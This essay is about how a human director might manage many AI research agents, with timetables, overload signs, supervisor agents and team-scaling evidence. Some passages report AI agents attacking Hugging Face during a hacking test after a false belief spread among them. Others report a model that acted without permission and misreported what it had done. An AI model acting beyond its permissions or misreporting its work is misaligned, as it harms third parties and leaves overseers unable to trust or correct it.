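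Cunningham spent the game writing down goals and commenting on drafts, which he compared to being a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a research lab. He said many lab heads lack the time to follow detailed statistical or conceptual arguments, so their students and postdocs have little incentive to check those arguments, and the lab can end up publishing superficial papers. He worries less about this with agents because verification takes little effort. That is a good reason for code and statistics, but a weaker one for conceptual arguments, such as whether a test for hidden aims really measures them, because a second agent may share the first one's mistake.

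He also noticed two problems with feedback. The director's comment may rest on a misunderstanding, which the agent needs some way to handle, and even when the comment is correct, it is unclear how widely the agent should apply it. Both problems will be more common when a director gives brief comments on four workstreams a day.

No agent did any work in this game, so the players read no real reports and met only errors that they or Kwa had imagined. The game can show which activities would fill people's hours if agents were this capable, but it can't measure the speedup or how many mistakes would get through. Two simulated days are also too short for any outer loop to finish. Kwa says that modeling many parallel projects would require a finer time scale, because the spreadsheet let players switch tasks only once an hour, not every few minutes. The exercise therefore gives no estimate of how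 many workstreams one person can steer.

### A day with four workstreams

A director might run two workstreams with trusted scores (sycophancy and prompt injection), one on weak-to-strong supervision, and one on whether a model hides its aims. With the illustrative times used earlier for unequal workstreams, answering every agent as soon as it stops would take about 86 percent of the day, leaving too little time to read results and choose questions.

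The director can instead see the agents at set times and let them wait in between:

| Start | What the director does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Check-ins on sycophancy, prompt injection and weak-to-strong supervision | 60 |
| 10:00 | Choosing questions and writing briefs, with messages from agents turned off | 120 |
| 12:00 | Second check-in on weak-to-strong supervision | 20 |
| 12:20 | Lunch | |
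| 13:00 | Hidden aims: reading the evidence and deciding which hypotheses to keep | 60 |
| 14:00 | Reviewing finished results | 120 |
| 16:00 | Check-ins on the first three workstreams, and instructions for the night | 60 |
| 17:00 | Unexpected problems and the log | 40 |

Check-ins now take 200 of the 480 working minutes, or 42 percent, and half the day goes to questions and review. This schedule leaves agents idle for part of the day, but that matters less than losing more of the director's time. The agents on weak-to-strong supervision work for 100 minutes after each of three check-ins, or about five hours a day. Those on hidden aims have one check-in a day and would finish a single test in 45 minutes, so the director should send them several tests at a time, including some that the first result may make unnecessary.

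The two scored workstreams run overnight because agents can work on them longest without needing a decision from the director. At the August study's pace, a team of five would propose about 50 methods between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take around 13 hours per team. The director's review block has room for eight methods in total, which could be the top three from each team and two picked at random from the others. Automated readers have to read the rest.

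If preparing the benchmarks for one new failure takes three to five hours, a director who sets aside two hours a day for questions can produce a new scored brief only every two or three days, with no time left to think about hidden aims.

Grouping check-ins into rounds is the only part of this timetable with a precedent, and the precedent is weak. METR's game had standups twice a day, but Kwa set that as a rule and did not compare it with alternatives. The other argument for rounds is that interruptions take time to recover from. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, cites research by Gloria Mark in which full recovery takes more than twenty minutes. Recovering from eight check-ins arriving at random could take over two and a half hours, whereas this timetable schedules all eight outside the time for questions and review.

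### Signs of overload and what to cut first

Danjou, who runs a company with between five and twenty agents on a busy day, says that three or four feel pleasant. Past his limit, he loses track of what an agent was working on, approves things he has not really read, thinks shallowly about the decisions that need him most, and ends up exhausted. He says the four come together because they draw on the same attention. This is one person's account, mostly of marketing, sales and office work, but a director can look for similar signs:

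| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| The director can't name a workstream's hypothesis before opening its report | Pause one workstream |
| Last night's results are still unread when it is time to start tonight's run | Skip tonight's run |
| Several reports in a row get approval with no question or change | Stop for the day and reread one of them tomorrow |
| The director keeps postponing the open question in favor of scored work | Move the open question to the first hour |
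| The time for choosing questions has disappeared for a week | Start nothing new until it returns |

A director with too much to read should cut the agents' output before cutting their own reading. Speculative experiments and overnight runs are the easiest to give up, because stopping them loses some compute time but saves a lot of reading. Next, the director should stop replacing finished workstreams. If that isn't enough, they should pause a whole workstream, choosing it by how much of their time each one takes. In the timetable above, sycophancy takes 40 minutes of check-ins and at least 45 of reading, while hidden aims takes an hour. Pausing sycophancy, the scored workstream, would therefore free more time, even though its short check-ins make it look easy.

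The director should keep the random sample and the time for choosing questions, whatever else is cut from the day. Time for choosing questions is easy to give up because nothing visibly breaks without it, but the agents then keep working on whatever the director thought of weeks ago.

### Agents that supervise other agents

A director who wants more workstreams than this can have an agent supervise the working agents. The supervisor reads their reports, answers their routine questions and sends the director a summary.

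Delegating supervision could save the director a lot of time. Suppose a workstream needs a decision every 100 minutes and the supervising agent makes four out of every five. The director then makes a decision for that workstream only once every 500 minutes. If each check-in takes 20 minutes, fan-out rises from 6 to 26.

If the supervising agent decides wrongly 10 percent of the time, there is a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of its four decisions was wrong. At about a third of check-ins, the director would start with work that had already gone wrong, and would read about it in a summary by the agent that made the mistake. Keeping that share to 10 percent would require an error rate of about 2.6 percent per decision. An agent that misjudges when to abandon an idea, as those that Kirgis and colleagues tested did, would make a poor supervisor.

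A summary also separates the director from the evidence. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) isolates this effect in an experiment where each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and tries to name the country. In one version, eight agents report their guesses and reasons to a manager agent, which gives the group's answer without seeing any part of the flag. With the same eight observers, the manager was right 57 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4 and about 48 percent when it ran on the older GPT-4o. The better model made better use of the reports, but neither could check them, and a director who reads only summaries has the same limitation.

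Each layer of delegation adds a handoff where relevant information can be lost. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a preprint that attributes the weak results of AI teams to this risk. Given the same amount of computing, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team. Teams did better when the researchers had deliberately corrupted the input text, because dividing the work helped filter out the noise. The tests covered only reasoning over text, so they are weak evidence about agents that run experiments.

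Supervision catches errors that parallel agents would otherwise pass on. Researchers at Google and MIT ran 180 experiments comparing ways of organizing agents. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cari aziende, più agenti IA non garantiscono risultati migliori*, errors grew 17.2-fold compared with a single agent when agents worked in parallel without communicating, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work. Kahn (2025) reports that on a task suited to teams, a coordinated team did 80 percent better than one agent and an uncoordinated team 57 percent better. A supervising agent is likely to help a director who already has many agents. Having a supervisor is a poor reason to add agents, though, since the supervised team still amplified errors more than one agent working alone.

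Agents that talk freely among themselves can agree on something false, which creates another risk for a summary layer. Pavlova and Tanaka discuss the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that a few agents had wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify some solutions. The belief spread over a message board and helped motivate the attack. A few agents expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. An accurate summary of what most of those agents believed would have hidden the problem.

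Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that, for safety, agreement under social pressure may be a worse sign than disagreement, because a group that still disagrees can correct itself. The director could therefore require every summary to list minority views, the decisions the supervising agent made by itself, and links to the original logs. The director could then check the summaries by opening one of those logs at random each day. This would take one of the eight places in the review block of the timetable above.

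### Whether people need to organize agents at all

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, used to think people would have to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies. In October 2026, he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong. He now sees organizing work as one more thing AI can learn to do, just as it learned to plan its own steps, which used to require elaborate prompts.

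Mollick's main example is OpenAI's announcement in September of a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Thousands of agents worked for 88 hours and sent each other about 2.7 million messages. People chose the goals, set up a few groups and changed direction once, while OpenAI's Codex passed the best ideas between groups. Mollick also tried this on a small scale. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for his newsletter, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences.

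His explanation is that much of management exists to deal with people's limits and conflicting interests. Agents don't seek promotion or guard their own areas of control, and messages between them take little effort. But he says he does not know how well they would handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organization's time. He also thinks conflicts of interest now arise between the agents and the people instead. OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it acted without permission in tests and misreported what it had done.

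Even if Mollick is right, his argument concerns only the work inside one workstream. The April study suggests that when nine agents work toward a shared score, assigning them roles is mostly unnecessary beyond giving them different starting points. A director could stop assigning roles but would still have to choose the goal and decide whether the result meets it. The Navier–Stokes run is a favorable case because a mathematical proof is unusually easy to accept or reject. If the question were about hidden aims, the result would be harder to judge, and nobody would have read the 2.7 million messages behind it.

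### More agents on one question

If agents can organize themselves, a director can add many more to each workstream with almost no extra attention, but the benefit of each added agent shrinks quickly. Ramez Naam reviewed the evidence in 2026 and concluded that extra agents mainly speed up the work. On harder problems, he finds that each tenfold increase in agents brings at best the same small gain as the one before, and often a smaller one.

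Naam calculates that if output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents, but if output grows as the number to the power 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. He also cites OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per researcher and ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That corresponds to a power of about 0.1, although some of the tokens surely went to work other than starting experiments. Naam is arguing against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, and he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

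Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support his point about speed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 used on Navier–Stokes, and that he would give the multi-agent approach less than a tenth of the credit.

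In a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, by contrast, teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, a description that fits scored workstreams well.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the work a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents does in a given time grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Nine agents working together would then do as much as three to five working independently, so a director should prefer to spread agents across questions. With a power of 0.6, 40 agents on one question do the work of about 9 independent agents, while four teams of 10 on separate questions do the work of about 16. The director gets the larger total only if the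 four questions are about equally valuable and the director has enough attention to steer all four.

On some problems, adding agents eventually makes the answer worse. In the main version of the Flag Game, agents try to identify a country from pieces of its flag, passing messages in pairs without a manager. Groups of GPT-4o agents were most accurate at 16 members and less accurate beyond that. Pavlova and Tanaka trace this to the evidence each agent holds. Some pieces of the flag point clearly to the right country, others point to a rival, and many are ambiguous. Agents with a clear piece keep their view, and the rest tend to copy what they hear.

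Suppose 30 percent of pieces clearly indicate the right country and 15 percent the rival, which is close to one setting of their model. In a group of N agents, the chance that nobody has a piece that clearly indicates the right country is 0.7ᴺ, or 24 percent with four agents and 0.3 percent with 16. The chance that nobody has a misleading piece is 0.85ᴺ, or 52 percent with four agents, 7 percent with 16 and practically zero with 64. Small groups often agree on a wrong answer, while large ones tend to split into two camps that cannot persuade each other. Their model reproduces the peak only when agents with ambiguous pieces also lean toward one answer and the mix of evidence varies between runs.

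Large groups are also harder to correct. Giving one-eighth of the agents a clear piece of the flag raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight and by about 17 in groups of 128. A director who finds a mistake should probably send the correction to every agent rather than tell one or two and hope it spreads.

Other changes helped without adding agents. When every agent could see all the others' guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54 to 81 percent. Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone. NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a press release from the company that employs Tanaka, presents the results as advice on an "optimal operating range" for businesses. But Pavlova and Tanaka caution against drawing conclusions about deployed agents from the game, and the peak at 16 comes from one model and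 one puzzle.

The type of workstream probably matters more than the number 16. When a workstream has a trusted score, its agents don't need to agree, because the highest-scoring submission wins and a stubborn minority does no harm. On an open question, the director has to combine the agents' opinions, and a larger team may only produce a more evenly balanced argument.

An easy precaution is to run one agent first. In the Google and MIT experiments, using several agents produced anything from an 81 percent gain to a 70 percent loss, depending on the task, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. VentureBeat reports that extra agents usually helped little or made results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

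### What human research groups suggest

Laboratory heads have long directed other people's research. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the heads of British life-science groups how many people they had and counted the papers each group published over five years. The 398 groups they analyzed averaged 7.3 members, including the head, and 22 papers. The number of papers rose as group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48 percent more.

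Output per person therefore fell, but apparently not because large groups were badly run. A straight line fitted the data as well as any curve they tried, with about 10 papers for a head working alone and 1.9 more for each additional member:

| Members besides the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
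| 30 | 67.1 | 2.2 |

On this reading, each new member adds as much as the last, and average output per person falls because the head's large contribution is spread over more people. Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers from many small groups than from a few large ones, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as the head.

Agents cost less than human researchers, who earned $150 an hour in the August study. An agent in the April study cost $22 an hour, about 15 percent of that rate, and the August agents cost under 3 percent of it, excluding GPUs. If agents behaved like junior colleagues, large teams under one director would be good value.

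That is a big assumption, and the study also has limits. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers. Larger groups mostly published more papers, with hardly any rise in journal prestige or citations. Successful scientists also attract more staff, which would make large groups look productive even if size had no effect. Other research is divided. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a review, found 12 research-team papers that each reached a single conclusion or none. Three reported diminishing returns, three increasing returns and three constant returns. Two found that output per unit of input peaked at a middle size, and one was unclear.

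Where researchers do find a group size at which output peaks, few groups are large enough to reach it. In *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*, professors' output rose with group size up to an estimated peak above six, but only about 4 to 10 percent of the professors, depending on rank, worked in groups of six or more. *What Is Wrong With the Current Evaluative Bibliometrics?*, an opinion article, cites studies in which small groups of co-authors made groundbreaking discoveries more often than large ones. Counting papers per person would not capture that difference.

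None of these numbers gives a limit on workstreams. A postdoc can work for a week between meetings and notice when an experiment makes no sense. If each member needs one hour of the head's time a week, a 40-hour week would allow 40 members, far more than the average of about six. Money, space and the supply of good people probably keep most groups smaller than the head's attention would allow. A director of agents has nearly the reverse problem, with plenty of workers that each need a decision after an hour or two.

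Members of a human group also bring different training and take over some of the judgment calls as they gain experience. In the British data, each postdoc added about 3.5 papers in five years and each PhD student about 1.5. Another copy of the same agent adds neither different training nor growing judgment, so a director who wants a team to work like a good laboratory may have to hire a second person.
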